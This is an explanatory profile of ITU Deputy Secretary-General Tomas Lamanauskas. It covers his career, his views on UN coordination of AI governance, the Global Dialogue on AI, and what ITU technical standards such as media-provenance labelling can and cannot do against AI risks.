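# Tomas Lamanauskas on AI governance, technical standards and the role of the UN

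## Who is Tomas Lamanauskas, and what power does his office have over AI?

Tomas Lamanauskas is a Lithuanian lawyer and former telecommunications regulator. He has been Deputy Secretary-General of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, since 1 January 2023, and his term ends on 31 December 2026. In that post he has spoken about how the UN should help govern artificial intelligence, what technical standards can do about its risks, and what happens to countries that lack the means to use it. The office gives his remarks some weight, but it gives him almost no power over the companies that build AI systems or the governments that could regulate them.

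### The International Telecommunication Union

States founded ITU in 1865 to coordinate telegraph signals, and it joined the UN system in 1949 (Alexander, 2026, *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling*). Modern communications still need this kind of coordination. Radio signals cross borders, so two neighbouring countries that put different services on the same frequency can disrupt both. Satellites need orbital positions where they will not interfere with one another, and phones from one country have to work on networks in another. Governments gave ITU much of the work of keeping the necessary registers and writing the common specifications.

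The agency has three sectors. The Radiocommunication Sector shares out the radio spectrum and registers satellite orbits. The Telecommunication Standardization Sector writes technical standards, and the Telecommunication Development Sector helps poorer countries build and run networks. A General Secretariat in Geneva serves all three.

ITU has 194 member states with one vote each. Roughly 900 companies, universities and other bodies also belong to it. They can help draft and adopt technical recommendations, but they have no say in who leads the agency. Member states choose its leaders at the Plenipotentiary Conference, held every four years, where they also set ITU's strategy and budget limits and can amend its founding treaties. Between conferences, a Council of 48 states oversees the secretariat.

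Other UN agencies have a single elected head. ITU has five elected officials, as ITU explains in its guide to the voting, and each may serve at most two four-year terms in the same post. The results that Capacity's *Former Veon executive is ITU deputy secretary-general* (2022) reported from Bucharest, and those that Alexander reported from Doha four years later, give these two teams:

| Post | 2023–2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
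|---|---|---|
| Secretary-General | Doreen Bogdan-Martin (United States) | Doreen Bogdan-Martin |
| Deputy Secretary-General | Tomas Lamanauskas (Lithuania) | Adel Darwish (Bahrain) |
| Director, Radiocommunication | Mario Maniewicz (Uruguay) | Eric Fournier (France) |
| Director, Standardization | Seizo Onoe (Japan) | Seizo Onoe |
| Director, Development | Cosmas Zavazava (Zimbabwe) | Nele Leosk (Estonia) |

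### What the agency and its Deputy can do

ITU's member states begin its Constitution, the agency's basic treaty, by recognising each state's sovereign right to regulate its own telecommunications, but they have accepted some limits on that right. The Constitution, its companion Convention and two sets of regulations bind every member. The Radio Regulations govern the use of spectrum and orbits, and the International Telecommunication Regulations cover traffic between countries. These rules apply to companies only indirectly, because each state must impose them on the operators it authorises.

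ITU has nothing comparable for AI. The first article of its Constitution lists the agency's purposes, and AI appears in none of them. Its AI work has to fit under wider headings, such as technical assistance to developing countries, studies and recommendations, or cooperation with other organisations on telecommunications in the "global information economy and society". These allow ITU to hold a conference, train officials or publish a standard, but not to license an AI model or fine its developer. ITU's technical standards, known as Recommendations, are voluntary unless a country writes them into its own law.

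The Deputy's personal powers are narrower still. Under the Constitution, he answers to the Secretary-General, assists her, carries out the tasks she entrusts to him and stands in for her when she is away. His authority therefore depends largely on what she delegates. ITU's *Tasks and Functions of the Deputy Secretary-General* (2023) sets out what Bogdan-Martin delegated in an order of April 2023. Lamanauskas received full authority over three units: the Conferences and Publications Department, the Information Services Department, and the division that manages ITU's buildings, including its construction project. He received a supporting role in strategic planning, human resources and finance, setting performance goals for the departments and checking whether they meet them. He also became responsible for coordination between the three sectors, under the slogan "One ITU".

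That list includes neither AI nor the writing of standards, which is the job of Onoe's sector. The task of coordinating the three sectors is probably his closest formal connection to AI, since AI affects radio networks, standards and development aid, and someone has to keep the sectors from working against each other. He presumably has the most direct authority over the AI software that ITU's own staff use, because he runs the information services department.

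The rest of his job is to bring governments and companies together and to represent ITU, both at other organisations' conferences and on bodies such as the UN's Inter-Agency Working Group on AI, which he has co-chaired for the agency. This gives him influence, especially over what gets onto an agenda. But his call for a rule or standard on AI does not commit any government to it. Member states decide ITU's policy collectively, and their own governments and legislatures decide whether any of it becomes law.

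### A career in telecommunications

Lamanauskas's campaign brochure, the Government of Lithuania's *Tomas’ Priorities for ITU*, includes a detailed curriculum vitae. The brochure was written to win votes, so its dates and employers are more useful than its descriptions of him. Lamanauskas taught computer science at a Vilnius secondary school for a year and spent two years as a legal adviser at a subsidiary of the national telephone company. In October 2001 he joined Lithuania's newly established Communications Regulatory Authority as head of its legal department, and he was its deputy general director from October 2004 to February 2007.

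Lithuania was opening its telephone market to competition in those years, and he also worked on the telecommunications chapter of its negotiations to join the European Union. The brochure cites European Commission figures from 2005 that put the country's mobile tariffs among the lowest in Europe. It is hard to know how much the regulator contributed to this. Still, in his first long experience of regulation, rules brought competitors into a market and, by his account, lowered prices.

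He then did similar work abroad. From February 2007 to June 2009 he was second-in-command at the telecommunications regulator of Bahrain, his successor's home country. For the next two years he ran the regulator of the British Virgin Islands, where his work included preparing networks for natural disasters. After a master's degree in public administration at Harvard, he advised the Prime Minister's Office of Vanuatu, a Pacific island state, on digital policy from July 2012 to May 2013.

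Lamanauskas has used Vanuatu as his example of what infrastructure can do for a small country. He was part of the government team that negotiated the country's first international submarine cable, which began operating in January 2014. According to the brochure, the national regulator reported in November 2014 that internet prices had fallen by 70 per cent. In a campaign interview with ITU News Magazine (2022), he said the cable had cut broadband prices by 70 per cent "immediately" and nearly doubled subscriptions. The two accounts differ on how quickly prices fell, and neither separates the cable's effect from that of other policies. The lesson he drew was that connection comes first, and that getting it takes money and a deal with a private company.

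Lamanauskas took his first job at ITU itself in June 2013, as head of corporate strategy, with the internet and cybersecurity among his subjects, and stayed until December 2015. In 2012, ITU's member states had met to revise the International Telecommunication Regulations, and 55 countries had refused to sign the resulting treaty. Their refusal stemmed from a long quarrel over the internet. As Alexander describes it, the United States and its allies wanted companies, civil society and governments to keep managing the internet together, while Russia and China preferred control by governments.

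He counts the repair of that breach among his main achievements. At the 2014 Plenipotentiary Conference, the member states agreed by consensus on what ITU should do about the internet and cybersecurity, and they adopted a set of development targets, the Connect 2020 Agenda. "When we looked for common ground, we found it", he told ITU News Magazine. As head of strategy he could prepare such an agreement, but the delegations had to reach it, so they deserve at least as much of the credit. The episode helps explain why he likes to seek agreement on limited, practical matters. In the same interview, he advised members not to get too discouraged when consensus fails and to concentrate on what they can agree on.

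From January 2016 to March 2019 he worked for a company, as group director of public policy at VEON, a telephone operator based in Amsterdam. VEON then had more than 210 million customers in 13 countries, among them Pakistan, Bangladesh, Algeria, Ukraine and Russia. He managed its relations with governments and worked to clear regulatory obstacles to its new products. He then moved to Envision Associates, a London advisory firm, and through it returned to ITU in April 2020 as a special adviser during the COVID-19 pandemic. There he helped bring UN agencies together with Facebook, Microsoft, SpaceX and others in talks on extending internet access. By the time he stood for election he had been a regulator, a government adviser, an international official and a company's representative to governments. That background makes it unsurprising that he treats companies as partners, and it is also a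 reason to notice when he says little about constraining them.

### The 2022 campaign

Only member states can nominate candidates for ITU's elected posts, and they can nominate only their own nationals. Lithuania's Permanent Mission in Geneva confirmed Tomas Lamanauskas's candidacy for the 2023–2026 term after a first diplomatic note of 7 May 2021.

The first part was partnerships for connectivity. The brochure argued that government money alone would never connect everyone and that private investment was flowing "but not everywhere", so ITU should bring investors, companies and states together. The second part was sustainability. He wanted every ITU project and standard to take account of climate change, and called net zero emissions by 2050 "an absolute minimum". Third, he promised to reform the organisation, with management by results, more transparency and faster decisions.

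Lamanauskas did not campaign on AI, which appears in neither the brochure's English text nor his ITU News Magazine interview. The interview's first question was about the role of digital technologies in a changing world, and he answered by talking about the pandemic, the people still offline and the climate. He could have raised AI, since ITU had been organising its AI for Good summit since 2017. But OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until November 2022, two months after the vote, and candidates for office at a telecommunications agency could still leave AI out without anyone finding it odd.

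Two passages in the interview nevertheless bear on his later role. Asked how ITU could stay relevant, he warned that now that every organisation had a digital strategy, ITU might become "just one more organization doing digital". He wanted it to be clear about what it knows and does best. A telecommunications agency that takes up AI faces the same problem more acutely. He also said that whenever he heard people talk about cyber risks, he thought of the 2.7 billion people who faced none, "but not for a good reason", because they had no connection at all. That is a fair point about priorities, though it does not make the risks any smaller for those who are online.

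Lamanauskas won the election for ITU Deputy Secretary-General in Bucharest on 29 September 2022. He received 105 votes, against 59 for Chaesub Lee of South Korea, who had run ITU's standardization bureau, and 12 for Gisa Fuatai Purcell of Samoa (ITU, 2022). He needed 89 to win and did so in the first round. The votes total 176, which matches the number of voting countries given in *Congratulations to Tomas Lamanauskas on winning the election for ITU Deputy Secretary-General* (2022) by RRT, the Lithuanian regulator where he had once been deputy head. ITU counted 179 states as present and voting, but its rules exclude blank and invalid ballots, which would account for the other three.

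### The job in 2026 and the choice of a successor

During the campaign he had called the Deputy's role the "least-defined" on the leadership team and compared it to that of a chief operating officer. His current portfolio fits the comparison. His speaker biography for the technology conference Techritory, on the page titled *Tomas Lamanauskas*, begins with ITU's financial sustainability and "operational excellence". It then says he leads the agency's work on attracting investment in digital infrastructure and on digital resilience, the ability of networks to withstand and recover from disruption. Only after that does it say he contributes "in parallel" to emerging technologies and to UN-wide development and governance processes. The biography doesn't use the word AI either.

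The summary also no longer mentions climate. In 2022 he ranked climate above every other challenge, and the biography ITU published for his time in office still lists it among his aims. The summary is only a few lines for a conference programme, so the omission does not show that he gave up the cause. But the text reflects how he or his office now chooses to describe the job, with AI secondary to finance and infrastructure.

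ITU's members chose his successor at the next Plenipotentiary Conference, in Doha in November 2026. Pham (2026) reported in *ITU re-elects Doreen Bogdan-Martin for second term as secretary-general* that Bogdan-Martin ran unopposed for Secretary-General and won 164 of 173 votes. The contest for Deputy was much closer, and the first two ballots produced no winner, according to The Peninsula's *Bogdan-Martin re-elected ITU chief as deputy’s election heads to third round* (2026). The candidates were Carlos Baigorri, head of Brazil's telecommunications regulator; Stephen Bereaux of the Bahamas, who had lost the 2022 race for the development bureau; and Adel Darwish of Bahrain, who has directed ITU's regional office for the Arab states since 2020.

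TeleSemana's *Adel Darwish es elegido secretario general adjunto de la UIT* (2026), drawing on the Brazilian outlet Teletime, reports that Baigorri had 56 votes to Darwish's 54 in the early ballots. Some of Baigorri's supporters then moved to Bereaux, which left Baigorri third with 51 votes, while Darwish stayed on 54. ITU's rules send the top two candidates into a final round after three inconclusive ballots. Darwish won that round on 13 November with 90 of 177 votes, one more than the minimum for a majority.

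Lamanauskas did not stand, although the rules allowed him a second term. ITU's *Elections* page, the official list of candidates, does not include him for any post. He was already missing in May 2026, when the list included Bosun Tijani of Nigeria as a candidate for Deputy but not yet Darwish. Lithuania nominated Jorūnė Mikulėnaitė-Baušienė that year for the Radio Regulations Board, a 12-member body that rules on disputes over spectrum and orbits. Because governments make the nominations, his absence could reflect Lithuania's decision as easily as his own. The candidate lists don't explain it, and neither his biographies nor the reports of Darwish's victory mention a next post for him.

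## What role does he want the UN to play in governing AI?

Lamanauskas wants the UN to help govern AI mainly by coordinating what its agencies already do. In his speeches he asks for common technical standards, practical help for governments that have no AI policy yet, and a forum that includes every country. He leaves enforcement to national governments. These modest aims follow closely from the work of the UN coordination group he co-chaired.

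### How UN bodies coordinate on AI

No single UN department is in charge of AI. The World Health Organization deals with AI in medicine, UNICEF with its effects on children, UNESCO with ethics and ITU with technical standards. The heads of these bodies meet in the Chief Executives Board (CEB), which the UN Secretary-General chairs. The board's High-Level Committee on Programmes works on policy that concerns several agencies.

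That committee created the Inter-Agency Working Group on AI in October 2020 and asked ITU and UNESCO to lead it, according to UN CEB's *Inter-Agency Working Group on Artificial Intelligence*. The committee wanted to combine UNESCO's work on ethics with ITU's technical knowledge. Lamanauskas later co-chaired the group with Gabriela Ramos, then UNESCO's Assistant Director-General for Social and Human Sciences. They reported to the committee, which reported to the board. Each agency in the group also answers to its own member states, so the co-chairs could persuade the other agencies but had little power to direct them.

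According to ITU's *Collaboration with the United Nations System* (2026), the committee received the group's final report in October 2025 and ended the group's mandate under the committee. The group continued as a permanent coordination body, with ITU and UNESCO as its co-chairs and secretariat. The document names the two agencies but no individuals, and the CEB's page is out of date because it still lists Lamanauskas and Ramos and the old reporting line. In July 2026 Lamanauskas presented the group's work with Maria Gabriel, an Assistant Director-General of UNESCO. He was probably still ITU's co-chair then, and Gabriel had probably taken over from Ramos.

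### The 2024 white paper

The group's main publication under Lamanauskas and Ramos was UN CEB's *United Nations System White Paper on AI Governance* (2024). In October 2023 the board's two committees had asked the group which UN institutions and international rules could help govern AI. The group received survey answers from 44 UN bodies and interviewed ten of them. The Committee on Programmes approved the paper on 16 April 2024, according to its first page.

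The agencies that answered the survey named more than 50 laws and other instruments. UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, which 193 states adopted in 2021, is entirely about AI, but many of the others are human rights treaties, labour conventions or rules on copyright and cybersecurity that governments might apply to AI. The agencies nominated the instruments themselves, and the group said it had not tried to assess their quality. The UN therefore has plenty of material to work with, but the survey doesn't show whether any of it has changed how a company builds or sells an AI system.

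The group found "no one-size-fits-all approach" to institutions and recommended that the UN continue with a "networked approach", in which agencies keep their specialities and cooperate. It saw lessons in civil aviation, shipping and nuclear energy, where international bodies have experience of audits and inspections, but warned that AI is much more decentralised. Nuclear inspectors can visit a known reactor and account for its fuel, but this kind of check is harder for an AI model, which a developer can copy to servers in a dozen countries.

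Most of the recommendations concern routine internal matters. The group wanted the UN to present its instruments as a single set, write rules for its own use of AI and hire more people who understand the technology. It also proposed sandboxes, or supervised trial settings, where countries could develop common methods of assessing AI risks. It advised building on current initiatives, partly because states take so long to negotiate new treaties and institutions.

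In effect, 40-odd existing agencies concluded that they should do the work themselves. They know their own work best, but they also had budgets and mandates to protect. The group admitted weaknesses, including poor coordination and a lack of in-house expertise.

### His case for using what exists

Lamanauskas made his fullest argument on 29 May 2024, when he and Ramos closed a day of talks on AI governance in Geneva. His exact words are uncertain in places because the transcript in Digital Watch's *From principles to implementation* (2024) is unofficial and machine-generated. For example, the European Union's new AI Office appears in it as a "UAI office".

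He began by saying that policymakers had been talking about generative AI for a year and a half, but that the UN had spent years writing standards, training officials and giving countries a place to meet. He cited the white paper's 50-odd instruments as proof.

He then argued that general principles need specialists to apply them. UNESCO's ethics framework covers every use of AI, but he also wanted governance built into health, farming, transport and disaster management. This seems to be his best argument for a network of agencies. A ministry judging a diagnostic tool needs medical evidence, and the World Health Organization is more likely to give good advice on that than a general AI office. But the same ministry may hear from several agencies at once, so somebody has to coordinate them. Many governments are also starting from very little. Lamanauskas said that ITU had sent a survey to 193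 countries and found that fewer than half had an AI strategy.

He ended by arguing for a "really pragmatic" approach to global governance, because technology would overtake anyone who waited for states to negotiate and sign treaties. That describes treaties fairly, but he said less about what the UN gives up by doing without them. Companies can ignore voluntary standards, even if those may be ready sooner. The white paper acknowledges that instruments negotiated and approved by states carry particular weight.

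The following year, in a podcast interview that Soumoshree Mukherjee wrote up for The American Bazaar, he said that ITU was "part of ecosystem" and that enforcement falls mostly to national governments, with ITU's help. This is consistent with ITU's lack of legal power over AI. He was also relaxed about the different approaches that the European Union, the United States and China have taken. Telephone companies once had competing mobile standards too, GSM and CDMA, and the industry converged over time.

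The comparison works well for technical compatibility, since a manufacturer gains from selling the same phone everywhere. It works less well for surveillance, censorship or military use, where governments disagree about what they want AI to do and a common specification would not settle the dispute.

Lamanauskas neither calls for a new UN agency for AI nor argues against one in these remarks. His other views lean against one, because if sector specialists should govern AI in their own fields, treaties are too slow and states do the enforcing, a new agency would have little to do. But this is an inference, and he could consistently support a small new body for the most advanced AI systems, which fit poorly into sectors such as health, farming or transport.

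### AI Governance Day and the later summits

ITU runs the AI for Good Global Summit in Geneva with dozens of other UN bodies. Lamanauskas recalled in his 2024 speech that it began as a "solution summit", where people looked for useful things to do with AI. He said they had since become more afraid of the technology and now discussed guardrails as well.

ITU responded with AI Governance Day, held on 29 May 2024, the day before the main summit. In remarks ITU published, Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin told participants that what was new was a "much sharper, stronger focus on governance". By Lamanauskas's count, the morning's round tables included 45 ministers or their representatives, 25 regulators, 25 UN representatives and more than 100 people from industry and universities. More than half came from developing countries. In a separate session, the heads of several UN agencies discussed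 their own role. ITU's *AI Governance Day* quotes Gilbert Houngbo, head of the International Labour Organization, who thought the UN system was "best placed to ensure that nobody is left behind".

In the closing session, Ramos supported Lamanauskas's case with examples. She said she and her colleagues had been "positively impressed" by how much the agencies were already doing. UNESCO was using its Readiness Assessment Methodology, a detailed review of a country's laws, skills and infrastructure, in 50 countries, and she credited it with helping Chile change its privacy legislation. She also acknowledged the exercise's limits, saying "we might not get it right the first time". Lamanauskas then summed up the day, saying participants wanted responsible frameworks tied to human rights, technical systems and national rules that could work together, international standards, and more sharing of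 resources such as computing power.

He opened the next edition, now called the AI Governance Dialogue, on 10 July 2025 with the same themes. According to the unofficial transcript in Digital Watch's *Opening address of the co-chairs of the AI Governance Dialogue* (2025), he welcomed more than 9,000 people, up from 1,500 the year before, and called the event "the most inclusive platform for AI governance". He said 76 per cent of the 2025 participants came from developing countries. Attendance probably grew less than it seems, because the 2024 figure was for a separate day before the summit, while the 2025 figure was for everyone in the exhibition centre on the third day of a four-day summit, including people who had come for other things.

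That evening he spoke of a "huge hunger" for inclusive AI governance, by which he meant access to skills and infrastructure and a seat at the table. The phrase comes from another unofficial transcript, Digital Watch's *Closing remarks* (2025), but ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) also quotes it. He added that "the real work begins now" and that dialogue had to lead to action.

The 2026 summit ran from 7 to 10 July. Together with another UN meeting, the WSIS Forum, it drew more than 12,000 people from 177 countries, according to ITU's *Geneva Digital Week unites the world to harness AI for humanity* (2026). That week, Lamanauskas spoke next door at a new UN forum that governments had spent the previous two years creating.

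### From the Advisory Body to the Global Dialogue

UN Secretary-General António Guterres appointed a High-level Advisory Body on AI in 2023. Lamanauskas's working group had at least a chance to influence it. The group shared its preliminary findings with the body's co-chairs in December 2023 and offered the finished white paper as the UN system's contribution.

In June 2024, before the Advisory Body published its final report, Guterres told ITU's Council that the world needed an independent scientific board on AI, comparable to the UN's climate panel, and a yearly policy dialogue. He suggested holding the dialogue alternately at the General Assembly and alongside AI for Good (UN Geneva, 2024). The Advisory Body's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, followed in September 2024. It also proposed a scientific panel and a regular dialogue, but it did not recommend a new international agency,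 a position close to the working group's.

Later that month member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, which committed them to creating the panel and the dialogue. When Guterres launched the dialogue a year later, he called the Compact "the first universal agreement on AI governance". Lamanauskas's documented comment is about how the Compact fits with the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), a process through which the UN has discussed digital development for two decades. At a discussion of the two, he and a UNESCO colleague stressed that digital governance was about results for communities as well as structure, according to a paraphrase in Digital Watch's *TikTok nears US takeover deal as Washington secures control*, a news page with an unrelated headline.

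The General Assembly set up the panel and the Dialogue in resolution 79/325, which ITU's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance at Palexpo, Geneva, Switzerland* (2026) dates to 26 August 2025. According to ITU's *UN Inter-Agency Working Group on AI*, the Assembly asked Guterres to support both within existing resources and to draw on the working group in doing so. States thus chose the kind of arrangement Lamanauskas had been describing, in which existing agencies supply the staff and there is no new regulator. ITU and UNESCO coordinated the secretariat of the first Dialogue, and the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinated the panel's.

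The UN announced the panel's 40 members in February 2026, and its co-chairs presented a first report when the Dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July. Guterres, the head of the UN, cited the science in warning about the speed of AI development, the concentration of power and the loss of shared truth. According to the automatic transcript of the opening, the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, he asked for "common baselines for frontier systems", meaning the most advanced models, and for common methods of verifying their risks. He also wants international law to ban weapons that select and kill people without human control, so he still thinks a treaty is worth waiting for to address some dangers.

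Lamanauskas spoke on the second day. The UN's automatic transcript, *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, misspells his name in several ways. He explained that the 20-year review of WSIS had given the working group the new task of mapping the UN's training and fellowships in AI, looking for gaps and reporting to the Dialogue. He then launched an expanded version of the UN AI Resource Hub, an online directory that the UN Development Programme had built with ITU and UNESCO. It listed more than 1,000 AI initiatives from 55 UN bodies, and he called it a "one-stop shop" for countries that want help.

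In that segment, Lamanauskas did not discuss the panel's findings or Guterres's proposals on safety. His job was to present the hub, so the omission is weak evidence of his opinions. But the hub, a searchable list of projects, is far smaller in scale than what Guterres had asked for the day before, which was common rules for the world's most powerful AI systems.

The Dialogue produced a co-chairs' summary of the discussion, but no treaty or binding decision. CADE describes the summary in *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Delegations from 163 countries attended, including more than 60 ministers. They will meet again in New York in May 2027.

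### Objections to a central UN role

The most obvious objection comes from the United States, which told the UN in September 2025, the month Guterres launched the Dialogue, that it opposed centralised international control of AI. It still attended the Dialogue. Marianna Richardson, a participant, reports in her notes on the meeting, *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 2, Part 2*, that the American delegate, Katy Strickland, spoke about spreading the use of AI and treating industry as a full partner. Strickland argued that companies often understand AI development better than governments do.

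Lamanauskas can answer the complaint about central control fairly easily, because he does not propose any. The complaint has more force against Guterres, who wants systems with global reach to meet common standards. But the lack of central control is also a weakness in Lamanauskas's approach. Guterres told the Dialogue that a handful of companies and countries hold most of the computing power, data and talent behind the most advanced systems. If their governments decline to act on what the UN agrees, the other delegations can do little, however many there are.

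His better defence is that the UN serves countries which other forums leave out. At the 2025 Dialogue Anne Bouverot, France's special envoy for AI and one of its co-chairs, said that AI governance "must involve all countries, not just a few". That is a good reason for the forum to exist even if it never restrains a leading AI company, since smaller states have to decide how to buy and regulate systems that others build. But the forum works less well than its attendance figures suggest. According to Richardson's notes, African delegates complained that high visa refusal rates keep their experts out of such meetings.

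A second complaint is that there are too many forums. By July 2026 a government interested in AI could follow the Global Dialogue, AI for Good and the WSIS process at the UN, as well as the work of the G7 and the OECD. ITU has tried to connect some of these by offering the summary of its 2025 event as material for the new Dialogue. Holding the Geneva meetings in one week also saves small delegations some travel.

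Gabriel's figures from the resource hub are the best evidence of the problem within the UN. She described AI training and support as "already system-wide but not yet systematized". Only 87 of the agencies' 623 initiatives, about one in seven, involved more than one UN body. That is low for a system whose officials have coordinated on AI since 2020, even though not every project needs a partner. The hub should make duplication easier to spot, but neither it nor the working group can make an agency give up a project. Lamanauskas's remark that results matter as well as structure is sensible, but it doesn't help a small mission in Geneva decide which meetings to attend.

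Another concern is that the summits mostly lead to more summits. The 2024 closing session was about moving from principles to implementation. In 2025 Lamanauskas called for a move from dialogue to action, and Bouverot warned that principles would "remain hollow" without practical tools. Before the 2026 Dialogue, participants in a consultation described by IRCAI, an AI research centre in Slovenia, were still asking for more than abstract debate. The UN has also been slow, even though it has avoided treaties. More than two and a half years passed between the working group's first briefing of the Advisory Body and the opening of a two-day meeting.

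The process has produced some things that did not exist in 2023, including an independent scientific panel with a published report. If UNESCO's part in Ramos's example of Chile was as large as she suggested, the example is the sort of result Lamanauskas means by implementation. But it came from patient work with one government, and a summit at most publicised it. The UN also has little evidence on how often such work succeeds. Gabriel told the Dialogue that AI tools and research products, about 500 of each, dominated the hub's portfolio, while training and the reporting of outcomes remained "comparatively limited".

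## Which AI risks does he name, and what can technical standards do about them?

Lamanauskas has named many AI risks, from deepfakes to water use, and he usually offers technical standards as part of the answer. Standards help most when companies and governments want to cooperate but lack a common method. They are much less effective against people who want to deceive, and they cannot determine how much risk a society should accept.

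### The EuroDIG keynote

He gave his broadest list of AI harms in a keynote on 19 June 2024 at EuroDIG, a European conference on internet governance held that year in Vilnius. The machine-made transcript in Digital Watch's *Main Topic 3* (2024) contains errors, such as "charity" for ChatGPT.

He started with disinformation and deepfakes, which he called a "daily reality" and found especially unsettling in a year when about half the world's population was going to the polls. He then mentioned gender bias, fears of an "existential threat" and the use of AI on the battlefield. He spent far more time on the danger that poorer countries will miss out on AI and on the electricity and water it consumes.

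He gave many figures but few sources. He said a "global study" had found gender bias in about 45 per cent of AI systems, but he did not name it, so his audience could not tell which systems the researchers had examined or what they had counted as bias. He also said that training a single model took more electricity than 100 American homes use in a year, that ten prompts could consume half a litre of water, and that data centres might within two years use twice as much energy as Japan. The last claim was probably a slip, since the International Energy Agency had forecast that January that data centres' electricity use could double by 2026, to roughly Japan's level.

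Lamanauskas also said that "we cannot focus solely on downsides". He said generative AI could add 4.4 trillion dollars to the world economy, and AI could cut greenhouse gas emissions by 5 to 10 per cent by 2030. He put the technology sector's own emissions at 1.7 per cent of the world total or more. These figures suggest that AI could save more emissions than the sector produces, but the sector already produces those emissions, while the savings depend on power companies, factories and transport firms choosing to use AI to reduce theirs.

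He also wanted guardrails, and welcomed the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, a binding treaty that the organisation's foreign ministers had adopted a month earlier. He called it a "notable exception" to the slowness of international law. Otherwise he repeated the case for pragmatism he had made in Geneva three weeks earlier.

### What he has said since

In the 2025 podcast interview that Mukherjee wrote up, Lamanauskas said "We need innovation to go very fast", and that standards then help the results to spread. Marija Pejčinović Burić, then the Council of Europe's Secretary General, had said when she spoke after him in Vilnius that innovation and regulation should "move in tandem". Letting standards follow innovation suits telephones better than deepfakes, because a late telephone standard mostly costs companies money, whereas a deepfake standard that arrives after an election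 cannot undo what voters believed.

The podcast write-up mentions hardly any AI harms. The danger it covers in most detail is damage to undersea cables. Lamanauskas said that about 500 cables carry 99 per cent of international internet traffic, and that about 200 breaks occur each year. On AI, he wanted more than a few countries to benefit.

His emphasis seems to have moved slightly from the harms of AI towards access to it. Some of the apparent change may come from the sources, because Mukherjee was selecting from a longer conversation, and the podcast was recorded at AI for Good, while the Vilnius speech was given alongside a new human rights treaty. In that speech he had already called exclusion from AI "one of the greatest risks" for many people and countries.

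He said very little on either occasion about AI that escapes human control. In the keynote he compared the fear to the *Terminator* films and said people disagreed about whether the danger was real, before adding that the risks he had listed "need to be addressed". Mukherjee's account does not mention loss of control or any other AI catastrophe. An official at a telecommunications agency has good reasons to leave that subject to others, so the omission is weak evidence of his private opinion. His argument for standards, however, concerns more ordinary harms and should not be read as an answer to the catastrophic ones.

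### How ITU makes a standard

Work on an ITU Recommendation begins with a "Question", the agency's name for a defined topic of study. ITU says a number of members must commit to supporting a new Question before a study group, a standing committee of experts, takes it on. Governments, companies that belong to the standardization sector, and universities can send proposals to any study group. Associates, a more limited class of member, can contribute only to the one group they have joined, according to ITU. The experts turn these proposals into a draft.

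ITU's *Standards approval* describes the next steps. When the study group considers the draft mature, it gives its "consent", and the director of the standardization bureau, currently Seizo Onoe, posts the text online. Members have four weeks to comment. If they request no more than editorial corrections, the draft becomes a Recommendation. Otherwise the experts revise it and usually post it for another three weeks. If members still have comments, the study group takes it up at its next meeting. It takes two member states to block the draft there, according to the thresholds in Campos's (2022) tutorial for study group leaders.

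ITU introduced this fast track in 2001. Approval now takes two months on average, compared with about four years until the mid-1990s. The two months don't include drafting, which can take much longer.

Texts with policy or regulatory implications must take a slower route to approval, under a rule restated in a draft revision by ITU (2023). At least 70 per cent of the states that reply to a consultation must first authorise the study group to decide, and then no state present may object. A study group could therefore approve a file format for labelling AI-generated images fairly quickly, but any state present could block a rule on when companies must use the label.

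ITU has more than 6,000 Recommendations in force. A Recommendation can have practical effect without being written into law, because a ministry or telephone company can refuse to buy equipment that does not meet it. Under World Trade Organization rules, governments are also expected to base their technical regulations on international standards in most cases, so a voluntary standard can affect what exporters make.

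The usual reason to follow an ITU Recommendation is that networks need common specifications to connect, as ITU points out. A phone that ignores the network's standard, for example, cannot make a call. AI companies face much less of this pressure, because an image generator can ignore a labelling standard and still make images, and some users will prefer one that does.

### What a label on a video can prove

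Lamanauskas called deepfakes one of the biggest challenges with AI and offered standards as a response, so media labelling is a useful test of what standards can do. For example, a minister's office might record a statement on a camera that follows a standard for tracing where media comes from. The camera computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. It attaches a record of when and how the video was made, and signs the hash and the record with a secret digital key. A viewer's software then computes the hash again and checks the signature.

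If both match, the viewer knows the holder of the key signed this file and that nobody has changed it since. An AI video generator can sign its output in the same way, with a record stating that the video is synthetic. It can also add a watermark, a faint pattern in the picture or sound that software can detect even after the attached record is gone.

A forger can get around this in several ways. The simplest is to use a generator that adds neither a record nor a watermark. A screenshot or a careless upload can remove the record, while cropping, compression or added noise may damage the watermark. The forger could also play a deepfake on a good screen and film it with a signing camera, which would put a valid signature on a false scene. A signature doesn't verify the caption either, so someone can still pass off real footage of one war as footage of another.

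The viewer then has a video with no label, which proves very little because most genuine videos have no label. Such a standard mainly helps honest people show that their material is authentic. It would be more useful if most cameras, AI generators and social networks adopted it, because a missing label would then be a reason for suspicion.

Detection software, which looks for traces of AI in unlabelled files, has a different problem. When deepfakes are rare, most of its warnings can be false. If 100 of 100,000 videos are deepfakes, a detector that catches 95 per cent of the fakes and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the real ones will flag 95 fakes and 4,995 genuine videos, so fewer than two in every hundred warnings will be correct. A standard can make companies test their detectors in the same way and publish the error rates. Newsrooms would then at least know how far to trust a warning, though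 the standard cannot remove the errors themselves.

### ITU's AI standards so far

In Vilnius, Lamanauskas said that about 200 AI standards were published or in development. In March 2026, Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin reported more than 470 to the ITU Council in ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026). Her total includes "related publications", so comparing the two figures may overstate the growth.

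Much of the work she described is about networks and media, such as predicting call quality, balancing traffic and compressing images. Some of it addresses risks Lamanauskas raised. One study group produced a standard for assessing the environmental impact of AI systems. Another is working on the security and identity of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. That work addresses a gap, since companies now let agents act across each other's systems. The report lists no standard for testing a model for gender bias or dangerous capabilities.

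ITU does part of this work with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which write standards for industry and are not UN agencies. Lamanauskas announced in 2024 that the three had launched a framework to coordinate their AI standards. ITU's *New global agreements on AI, metaverse and sustainability* (2024) reports that they held their first International AI Standards Summit in New Delhi that year, alongside an ITU assembly where members made AI a standards priority. A second summit, in December 2025, adopted the Seoul Statement on developing international AI standards. There is also a shared database of more than 800 standards and technical publications, including some from the engineering association IEEE.

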